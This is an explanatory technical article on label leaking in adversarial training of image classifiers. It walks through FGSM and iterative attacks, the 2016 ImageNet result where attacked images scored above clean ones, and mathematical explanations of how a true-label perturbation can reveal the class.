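# Label leaking in adversarial training with one-step attacks

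## Adversarial examples and training on them

Label leaking makes an image classifier look more resistant to attack than it is. It can arise when engineers train a classifier on images altered to make it fail and use the correct label to compute the alteration. The altered image then carries a trace of that label, which the classifier learns to use. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* after finding that one of their networks classified attacked photographs more accurately than unaltered ones.

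An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class. An adversarial example is a picture that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states this as two conditions: the distance between the original x and the altered x′ is small under some chosen measure, and the model's class for x′ differs from the true one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. The network still misclassified many of the altered images after they were printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone.

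The limit on how small a perturbation must be is usually written ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Common test settings are ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ε = 4 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

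A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and its adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked test images that it classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy means little unless the attack and ε are reported with it, because a weak attack yields a high score for any model. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so a perfect search for adversarial examples could never push accuracy above its clean level. If a model scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones, something is wrong with the attack.

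### One step against the loss

Training and attacking both work through the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on image x if the right answer is y. For classifiers the standard choice is

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

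Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, with no entry larger than ε in either direction. The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to x a straight-line approximation may serve:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. Each pixel has its own term and the terms do not interact, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Put together, this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

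x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_true))

Take an image with only three pixels, ε = 8, and a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.70.

| Pixel value | Gradient | Change | Attacked value | Predicted rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.02 | +8 | 108 | 0.16 |
| 150 | −0.05 | −8 | 142 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.01 | +8 | 208 | 0.08 |

The loss starts at 0.36 and should rise by 0.64 to about 1.00, which lowers the probability of the true class from 0.70 to 0.37. Brightening all three pixels by 8 is a change of the same size in a different direction. By the same estimate, it should lower the loss by 0.16 and make the model more confident in the right answer. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full ε.

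Real images have many more than three values; a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Even if the gradient at each value averages only 0.0002 in size, a hundredth of the first pixel's in the table, the predicted rise at ε = 8 is still 4.9. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this accumulation. They argued that networks behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes add up. For a linear classifier, FGSM is exact. Their logistic regression model, which gives each pixel one weight, had a 1.6% error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised it to 99% at an ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 64 out of 255).

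FGSM fools ordinary deep networks, but the linear explanation for why it works has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

### The label as an input

The loss depends on an image and a class, so the attacker must choose a class before computing the gradient. FGSM as published uses the true label, which is the correct class from the dataset. The attacker could instead use the predicted label, which is the class the model outputs for the clean image. The two attacks differ only when the model misclassifies the clean image, because otherwise the labels are the same.

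A third choice avoids the correct answer altogether. The least-likely-class attack looks up the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, y_LL, and moves the image towards it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss on the least likely class. The idea first appeared in a multi-step attack by Kurakin et al., who proposed it because ImageNet has many similar classes. An attack that only pushes the prediction away from the true class may change it from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the least likely class for a dog might be an aeroplane.

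FGSM and the single-step form of the least-likely-class attack are both one-step attacks: they compute one gradient and spend the whole ε on it. An iterative attack takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y_true)))

Clipping moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so ten steps of +1 raise it only to 108. The physical-world experiments used a step size α of 1 and, for ε = 8, ten steps. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, the perturbation can follow curves in the loss surface, which a single step cannot do.

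Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, is the same loop started from a random point inside the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues adopted this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture explains why PGD became the standard test of robustness.

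### What the attacker can see

All these formulas require the attacker to compute the model's gradient. A white-box attacker can do this because they know everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not have the weights. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) lets this attacker know the architecture and training procedure and, in a stronger version, query the model.

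In the usual black-box attack, called a transferred attack, the attacker trains a separate model, computes adversarial examples on it, and presents them to the target, which often misclassifies them too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that an Amazon-hosted digit classifier misclassified 96.19% of images attacked using a substitute model built from 800 queries, at an ε of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

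A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks ought to be at least as strong. When they turn out weaker, the likely cause is gradient masking: adversarial examples exist close to the image, but the model's gradient does not point usefully towards them, so attacks that follow it fail. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* used the term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients, and showed that adversarial examples transferred from another model get past them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one major conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Another of their warning signs is a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) listed masking among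 the most common reasons why a defence looks effective at first but is later broken.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the obvious response: show the network attacked images, with their correct labels, while it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed images. For each batch, the trainer attacks the images using the network's present weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the results. By Danskin's theorem, this update is a step in the right direction if the inner search has found the true maximum. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that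 the loss still fell steadily. If the search is poor, training can lower the loss on the perturbations it found while other allowed perturbations still produce a higher loss.

A good search takes a lot of computation, because each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. FGSM therefore roughly doubles the computation per batch, while PGD with seven steps, the setting that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, multiplies it by about eight. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same modest network on CIFAR-10 by both methods and measured 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 with PGD. The extra computation was much harder to manage on ImageNet in 2016, where Kurakin and colleagues tried iterative attacks in training, gained nothing from them, and settled on one-step attacks.

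Early results with FGSM training were good. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. They set ε to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. People can still read the digits after such a large perturbation because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Clean test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training. On FGSM images, adversarial training reduced error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

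Adversarial training does not generally improve accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy). People had concluded that it did, by acting as a regulariser, a device against overfitting, and that it also added some resistance to attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and only two models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points or less. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under a strong standard battery of attacks. MNIST is not in that comparison, but Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network went from 99.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training to 98.8% with PGD training.

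The second half rested on a narrow test. Goodfellow and colleagues measured resistance mainly with FGSM computed from the true labels, the same method they had used to make the training images. They also tried one transferred attack. FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network gave the adversarially trained network an error of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed with its own gradients. By the reasoning about white-box attacks above, the network's own gradients should have produced the higher error. The gap is under two points and drew little attention in 2014, but Tramèr and colleagues later cited it as an early hint that such models might remain vulnerable to black-box attacks.

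## 2016: attacked images become easier to classify than clean ones

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* extended adversarial training from small pictures of digits to ImageNet in November 2016. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, on 50 machines, each of which processed 32 images per training step. At each step, each machine replaced 16 of its images with attacked versions, made using the network's current weights, and left the other 16 clean. Mixing clean and attacked images in one batch mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals according to averages over the batch.

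The two halves did not count equally. The training loss was

Loss = [ sum of the clean losses + λ · (sum of the attacked losses) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

with m = 32 images in the batch, k = 16 of them attacked, and λ = 0.3. The denominator comes to 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the attacked images carried 4.8/20.8 of the total weight, or about 23%.

A network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new value for each image. They sampled from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 and took the absolute value, excluding values above 16. About half of the resulting values are below 5, and fewer than one in ten are above 12. The first 10,000 training steps used only clean images. Training stopped after about 150,000 steps, when the network had seen on the order of 100 million attacked images. They tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images,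 which are not in the training set.

They ran this recipe with FGSM, which uses the true label, and with the one-step least-likely-class attack, which does not. They then tested each network on the attack used to train it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network ranks the correct class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct class among its top five.

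| Attack in training and test | Measure | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least likely class | top-1 | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Least likely class | top-5 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| FGSM | top-1 | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| FGSM | top-5 | 93.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

The network trained on the least-likely-class attack lost four or five points of top-1 accuracy under attack, about what one would hope for from a defence. The FGSM network gained between 9.6 and 12.1 points. Its 88.7% on attacked photographs is ten points above the 78.4% that the same architecture reached on clean photographs after ordinary training. In a separate comparison that stopped after 90,000 steps, an FGSM-trained network also did better under attack, scoring 74.9% on clean images and 85.3% at ε = 8.

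### What 88.7% against 76.6% implies

The FGSM network misclassified 23.4% of the clean validation images (11,700) but only 11.3% of the attacked versions at ε = 8 (5,650). The attack therefore corrected at least 6,050 images, over half of the network's clean errors. The true number is probably higher, because each image that went from right to wrong must be offset by another that went from wrong to right. The top-5 proportion is similar, with FGSM correcting at least 1,850 of 3,400 clean errors.

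The attacker moved each pixel value up or down by 8, in the direction that was supposed to make the correct class less likely. This did not make the photographs clearer, but it probably added information about the correct class, because the attacker had used that class to compute the directions.

A working attack cannot make images easier to classify, because it could always leave them unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues divide adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy and call an attack "defective" if the ratio is above 1.

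Some defences still appear more accurate under attack than without one. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, that was reported to be 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate with one. Its designers replied that it removes noise from its inputs, which makes it more accurate. Carlini answered that leaving the inputs unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any they had used.

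The cause there was a fault in the evaluation code, unrelated to labels. Carlini (2024) reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the code had replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate of it, and that changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack to 0%. Accuracy above the clean level therefore shows that the attack is broken, but label leaking is only one possible cause.

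The FGSM results contain a second warning sign. Accuracy rises from 86.2% at ε = 2 to 88.7% at ε = 8, but a larger ε should not weaken an attack, because an attacker who may change pixels by 8 may also change them by only 2. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to suspect any attack whose success falls as the allowed perturbation grows, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist that Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote. This sign is weaker than the first, because one-step attacks can produce it without any label leaking. They always use the full ε and can overshoot. Under the least-likely-class attack, the accuracy of an Inception v3 with no adversarial training rises slightly, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16.

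### A definition for single images

Kurakin and colleagues defined label leaking for individual images. An image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies a version attacked with a method that uses the true label but misclassifies a version attacked with a corresponding method that does not. If enough labels leak, accuracy on attacked images can rise above accuracy on clean ones.

This definition doesn't involve the clean image, so labels can leak even when attacked images are no easier to classify than clean ones. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly when they are clean, 70 after a true-label attack and 60 after a label-free one. At least 10 labels have leaked, because the number of leaks is at least the difference between the two attacked scores. But 70 is below 80, so comparing only clean accuracy with accuracy under the true-label attack would not reveal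 the leak.

The ImageNet network could easily have produced a normal-looking result. An evaluator who recognised 88.7% as impossible might have patched the attack to keep the clean photograph whenever the network already got it wrong. FGSM can have spoiled at most 5,650 of the 38,300 photographs that the network classifies correctly when clean, so the patched score would have been between 65.3% and 76.6%. That is believable for a defended network, but the patch would not have reduced the leak.

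The definition works only if the two attacks are about equally strong apart from the label. Otherwise, it counts an image as leaked just because the label-free attack is stronger. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests of ordinary networks at ε = 2, FGSM left one Inception v3 with 40.7% accuracy, while the least-likely-class attack left another, apparently trained for longer, with 30.8%. Applying the definition literally to those results would probably count several thousand labels as leaked, even though an ordinary network has never trained on attacked images and so could not have learned to read labels from them.

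Later papers have not always kept to this definition. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy at larger perturbations than at smaller ones, which is the second warning sign above. The 2016 paper offers some precedent. Its appendix plots accuracy under several one-step attacks for a network trained only on the least-likely-class attack. Under some of these attacks, accuracy rises with ε over part of the range. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the rise to label leaking, even though that network never trained on perturbations built from true labels.

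Privacy researchers use the similar phrase "label leakage" for an unrelated problem, in which several organisations train a model together and those that hold only input data try to infer the private labels that another holds. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) surveys this problem.

### Why the digits had hidden it

If training on FGSM images causes label leaking, the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way in 2014 should show it too. Kurakin and colleagues reexamined that network and found a small amount of leaking. It was greatest at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, where 79 of the 10,000 test images leaked their labels.

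Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented. At the nearby setting of ε = 0.25, the network had misclassified about 1,790 of the 10,000 test images after FGSM, compared with about 78 when the images were clean. Kurakin and colleagues report that error on attacked digits exceeded error on clean digits at seven values of ε between 0.05 and 0.5. They do not explain why their list omits 0.15, 0.2 and 0.35.

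MNIST also left little room for accuracy on attacked images to exceed accuracy on clean ones. The network made only 78 errors on clean images, so an attack that corrected all of them and caused no new ones would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet the network made 11,700 errors, and the perturbation could help it classify the photographs it had got wrong from their content alone. The same training method could therefore give an absurd result on ImageNet without drawing notice on MNIST.

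### What the 2016 experiments tested

Kurakin and colleagues believe label leaking happens because one-step methods that use the true label perform "a very simple and predictable ...". In this way, the procedure that creates the training images accidentally adds information about the correct label to them.

Two observations support this explanation. The effect disappeared with attacks that do not need the true label, and with an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps give more varied and less predictable results than a single large one. Other one-step methods that need the true label also produced the effect, though to a lesser degree.

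The published figures only partly support the first observation. The results above use the least-likely-class attack instead of FGSM in both training and testing, so they show only that a network trained and tested on attacks that don't use the true label does not score above its clean accuracy. The definition requires testing the FGSM-trained network with an attack that doesn't use the true label, and the paper never reports that test for ImageNet. The comparison at 90,000 steps again tests the FGSM-trained network with FGSM, and the appendix plot and the published results for iterative attacks cover only a network trained on the least-likely-class attack.

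The missing test matters because an FGSM-trained network could score 88.7% on FGSM images for more than one reason. It may infer the label from the perturbation, in which case its accuracy should fall sharply when the perturbation no longer depends on the label. Or training may have changed its loss surface so that almost any single large step lowers the loss, in which case accuracy might stay high under a label-free attack too. The attack would fail in both cases, but only the first is label leaking as Kurakin and colleagues defined it.

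*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) supported the second possibility. It reproduced the original effect, with higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones after FGSM training. It also found the effect when the attack had no access to the true labels, a setting where Kurakin and colleagues had seen accuracy stay about four points below the clean level. Its proposed explanation is based on comparing the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at altered versions of that image. In one comparison, the correlation was slightly negative at small perturbations, between about 1 and 3, for a network trained by Kurakin and colleagues' method. A negative correlation means that the direction that increases the loss has roughly reversed. Part of a large step along the original gradient then lowers the loss, and the image can end up easier to classify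 than it was at the start.

On this view, the effect is a natural result of adversarial training, and any network trained on one-step examples may show it. But the negative correlation was slight, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* offers it only as a possible reason. It is hard to say whether such a slight correlation could account for 6,050 corrected photographs. Leaked label information is the simpler explanation for a gain that large, if a perturbation made only of pluses and minuses can carry enough information to identify one class among a thousand.

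## How a perturbation built from the true label reveals it

The label's effect on an FGSM perturbation is easiest to see in a classifier with only two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a single score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The usual loss, −log p(y | x), then becomes

J(x, y) = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))),

and its gradient with respect to the image is

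∇J(x, y) = −(1 − s) · y · ∇f(x),

where s is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Since 1 − s is always positive, it does not affect the signs, and the FGSM perturbation is

η = −ε · y · sign(∇f(x)).

The image and the network's weights determine the pattern sign(∇f(x)), and the label determines only whether FGSM adds or subtracts it. Suppose the gradient of the score at three pixels is 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, and ε = 8. If the image's label is +1, FGSM changes the pixels by −8, +8 and −8. If the label is −1, the signs are reversed. Anyone who knows the pattern can therefore recover the label from the change in a single pixel.

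Because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, the trace of the label is equally strong on every image, even when the model is so confident that the raw gradient is tiny.

With more classes, the network computes one raw score, or logit, z_k for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities p_k. The gradient of the loss becomes

∇J(x, y) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) · ∇zₖ,

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This equals the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. The average is the same whatever the label is, so changing the label only changes which logit gradient FGSM subtracts. That can be enough to change many of the signs. Take three classes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an image with four pixels:

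| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of logit A | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Gradient of logit B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of logit C | −1 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| FGSM signs if the label is A | − | + | − | + |
| FGSM signs if the label is B | + | − | − | − |
| FGSM signs if the label is C | + | + | + | − |

Ten plus or minus signs can form 1,024 patterns, more than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Inception v3 takes more than 260,000 pixel values as input. The perturbation therefore has ample room to identify the class.

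Mądry and colleagues explain label leaking slightly differently, saying that FGSM produces "a very restricted set of adversarial examples" that the network can overfit to. The set is restricted, since for given weights FGSM can produce at most one perturbation per class for each image. But FGSM with the predicted label is just as restricted, so this does not by itself explain why accuracy on adversarial examples would rise above accuracy on clean ones.

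### Finding the label without the clean image

A network that classifies an attacked image is not given the pattern sign(∇f(x)), which varies between images. The label would be very hard to extract if these patterns had nothing in common, but it is much easier if perturbations for the same class are similar across images.

In the blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, Yuchen Lu, a doctoral candidate at the Mila laboratory in Montreal, tested on MNIST whether the perturbation reveals the label. Lu used a three-layer network with random weights to compute the gradient of the loss for each digit with its true label, and kept only the signs. A linear classifier, which gives each pixel one weight per class, was then used to recover the labels from these signs alone. The post reports "96% validation error" and treats this as confirming the hypothesis, but it almost certainly means 96%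 accuracy, because random guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90%.

However, the experiment has no control. The signs depend on the image as well as the label, because the image determines which of the network's units are active. A linear classifier can get about 92% of MNIST digits right from the pixels, so some of the 96% may come from the digit's shape. Lu could have separated the two effects by computing the gradients with random labels and testing whether the classifier could recover those labels, as researchers later did with trained networks.

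In Lu's explanation, the gradient is a product of two parts: the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the image. Lu argues that the second part is almost constant across images of the same class because they activate the network in similar ways.

*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves something similar for two-class networks with one hidden layer and random weights, and presents its results as extending and verifying the idea of label leaking. The network computes f(x) = a · σ(Wx), where W holds the input weights, a holds the output weights, and σ sets negative values to zero. Its gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ·D·a, where D marks which hidden units are active for the image.

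The gradient varies because different images activate different units, but it tends to point in roughly the same direction as Wᵀa, the gradient when every unit is active. The proof outline assumes each unit is active with probability one half, independently of everything else. The inner product of the two gradients then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md), for d inputs and m hidden units. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and, say, 4,096 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so the mean is about 20 standard deviations above zero.

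The perturbation contains the gradient multiplied by −y. Its inner product with Wᵀa therefore almost always has the opposite sign to the label, and this one linear rule recovers the label from every perturbation. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the raw gradient rather than its signs, and extended the proof to networks whose weights have moved little from their random starting values. In experiments outside those conditions, with larger learning rates, other attacks or adversarially trained networks, the perturbations were no longer perfectly separable, but a linear classifier still did much better on them than on the original images.

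A linear classifier does badly on CIFAR-10 images, so CIFAR-10 allows a comparison that MNIST does not. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted simple models to clean CIFAR-10 images and to perturbations taken from adversarial examples. A linear model classified 49.9% of the clean images and 91.5% of the perturbations correctly. A two-layer network reached 70.1% and 99.9%. These are training accuracies, and the attack searched for the most harmful perturbation instead of taking a single FGSM step.

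Yu and colleagues studied availability attacks, which add small perturbations to images before release so that a model trained on them fails on ordinary images. They suspected that these attacks work because the perturbations are easier to learn than the content of the images. To test this, they generated synthetic perturbations without a network, as random points clustered by class. These were as effective as the existing attacks and took seconds instead of dozens of hours to generate for ImageNet. Networks will therefore rely on a faint signal that predicts the label even when the image also contains useful features.

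In adversarial training, the network receives the sum of the picture and the perturbation. The picture is much stronger at any one pixel, but the perturbation's contributions add up over many pixels. If a detector multiplies each value of a CIFAR-10 image by the sign of the perturbation at that position and sums the results, a perturbation with ε = 8 contributes 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. The picture would typically contribute about 3,300 if its values varied independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 60. Real pixels do not vary independently, so this is only a rough guide. Goodfellow and colleagues described a related effect as "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. In their description, a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals are much larger.

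The label is harder to extract from a perturbed image than from the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues proved that attacked images are linearly separable only when the number of pixel values is much larger than the number of images. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since it has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) fitted logistic regression to perturbed CIFAR-10 images, whereas earlier work had examined only the perturbations. Four kinds of availability attack produced images with a strong linear relationship to the class labels. The relationship was moderate for error-maximising perturbations, the kind used in adversarial examples.

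### What an attacked image can tell about its label

Information theory sets a limit on what any attack without the true label can add. When the attack uses the predicted label, the attacked image is a function of the clean image alone, because the clean image and the fixed weights determine the prediction. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(x_adv; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing an image cannot add information about a label that the processing never had access to. The same holds for the least-likely-class attack, and for an attack that also uses random numbers unrelated to the label.

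The best possible accuracy on images attacked with predicted labels cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on clean images. Given any classifier for the attacked images, we can classify a clean image by running the attack on it, which doesn't require the true label, and passing the result to that classifier. This procedure is as accurate on clean images as the classifier is on attacked ones.

When the attack uses the true label, the attacked image is a function of both x and y, so the inequality no longer applies. The attacked image may identify the label completely even if the clean image reveals nothing about it. At test time, this extra information comes from the evaluator, who supplies the true label to run the attack.

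The limit applies to the best possible classifier, so an imperfect model may still do better on attacked images than on clean ones without any leaked information. Suppose a two-class model gets 80 of 100 images right. An attack using the predicted labels changes the model's answer on 15 of the 20 wrong images and on 5 of the 80 right ones. With two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The attack adds no information, and a better classifier could have reached 90% on the clean images.

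For the same reason, the limit alone cannot show that the 88.7% on ImageNet came from leaked labels. The best networks have since passed 90% on clean ImageNet photographs, so the photographs contain enough information to reach 88.7%.

Lu doubted that the least-likely-class attack would prevent leaking, because images of the same class might often share a least likely class, so the perturbation would still correlate with the true label. That is possible, but the correlation must come from information already in the clean image. The perturbation could make that information easier for a weak model to use but could not add to it.

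### Why a linear classifier cannot profit

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w · x + b, with one weight per pixel. Its gradient is w for every image, so with two classes FGSM can produce only two perturbations, −ε·sign(w) for the label +1 and +ε·sign(w) for the label −1. The perturbation therefore fully reveals the label, but the classifier cannot benefit from this.

The margin y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. After the attack it is

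y·f(x_adv) = y·f(x) − ε·y²·(w · sign(w)) = y·f(x) − ε·‖w‖₁,

because y² = 1 and multiplying each weight by its own sign gives its absolute value. The sum of those absolute values is ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of the weights. With weights of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 and ε = 8, the margin falls by 8 × 0.08 = 0.64 for every image of either class. No wrong answer can become right, so accuracy under FGSM can never exceed clean accuracy.

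Training does not teach the linear classifier to exploit the perturbations, because the attacker recomputes them from the current weights. If w changes in a way that would have made the old perturbations useful, the new ones still lower the margin by ε·‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of such a model amounts to adding this penalty inside the loss, somewhat like L1 regularization, which discourages large weights.

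A linear classifier could exploit the perturbations if they stayed fixed. Suppose they are computed once from a classifier with weights w₀, and a second linear classifier is then trained on the perturbed images. If the second classifier chose weights proportional to −sign(w₀), every perturbation would raise its margin. This can happen in an availability attack, where the perturbations are already part of the data. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, so the network can benefit from them only if its gradient at the clean image is misleading about how its score changes over a full step. This requires the score to be nonlinear in the input.

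### A curved score in one dimension

A single input x is enough to show how this works. Let x be either +0.01ε or −0.01ε with equal probability, and let a separate coin flip decide the label y, so that x carries no information about y. The model's score is

f(x) = −sin(3πx / (2ε)).

On clean inputs, the angle 3πx/(2ε) is ±0.015π, or ±2.7 degrees. At x = +0.01ε the score is −0.05, so the model predicts −1. At x = −0.01ε the score is +0.05, so it predicts +1. Clean accuracy is 50% because the label is a coin flip.

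FGSM needs the slope of the score,

f′(x) = −(3π / (2ε)) · cos(3πx / (2ε)).

The cosine of ±2.7 degrees is positive, so the slope is negative at both inputs. The FGSM step is −ε · y · sign(f′(x)) = −ε · y · (−1) = +ε · y. An input labelled +1 therefore moves right by ε, to 1.01ε or 0.99ε. The angle there is 272.7 or 267.3 degrees, whose sine is close to −1, so the score is close to +1. An input labelled −1 moves left by ε and its score is close to −1, so the model classifies every perturbed input correctly.

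When the attack uses the predicted label, it adds ε times the model's prediction to the input. The input +0.01ε, for which the model predicts −1, moves to −0.99ε, where the score is close to −1. The input −0.01ε moves to +0.99ε, where the score is close to +1. Neither prediction changes, so accuracy stays at 50%. By the information argument, no classifier could do better against this attack, because x is independent of y.

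An iterative attack also uses the true label, but it recomputes the slope at each step. For an input labelled +1, it starts by moving right to lower the score. The score falls until the angle reaches 90 degrees, at x = ε/3, where f = −1. Beyond that point the slope is positive, so the attack turns back. With steps of ε/10 from +0.01ε, it reaches 0.31ε, overshoots to 0.41ε, and then alternates between the two. The model is wrong at both, with scores of −0.99 and −0.94. An input labelled −1 ends near −ε/3, where the score is close to +1, so the model is wrong there too and accuracy is 0%.

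| Input | Label | Clean | FGSM, true label | FGSM, predicted label | Iterative attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.01ε | +1 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| +0.01ε | −1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| −0.01ε | +1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| −0.01ε | −1 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

By the 2016 definition, half of the labels have leaked, namely those in the first and last rows. The model gets these inputs right under the true-label attack and wrong under the predicted-label attack. They are also the inputs it gets wrong when clean, which are the only ones on which the two attacks differ.

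The example also connects the two explanations of the 2016 result, leaked information and a curved loss surface. The label determines whether x ends up near +ε or −ε, and the curve gives the correct score at each position. Without both, accuracy would not rise above 50%. Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of curvature in trained networks in 2017.

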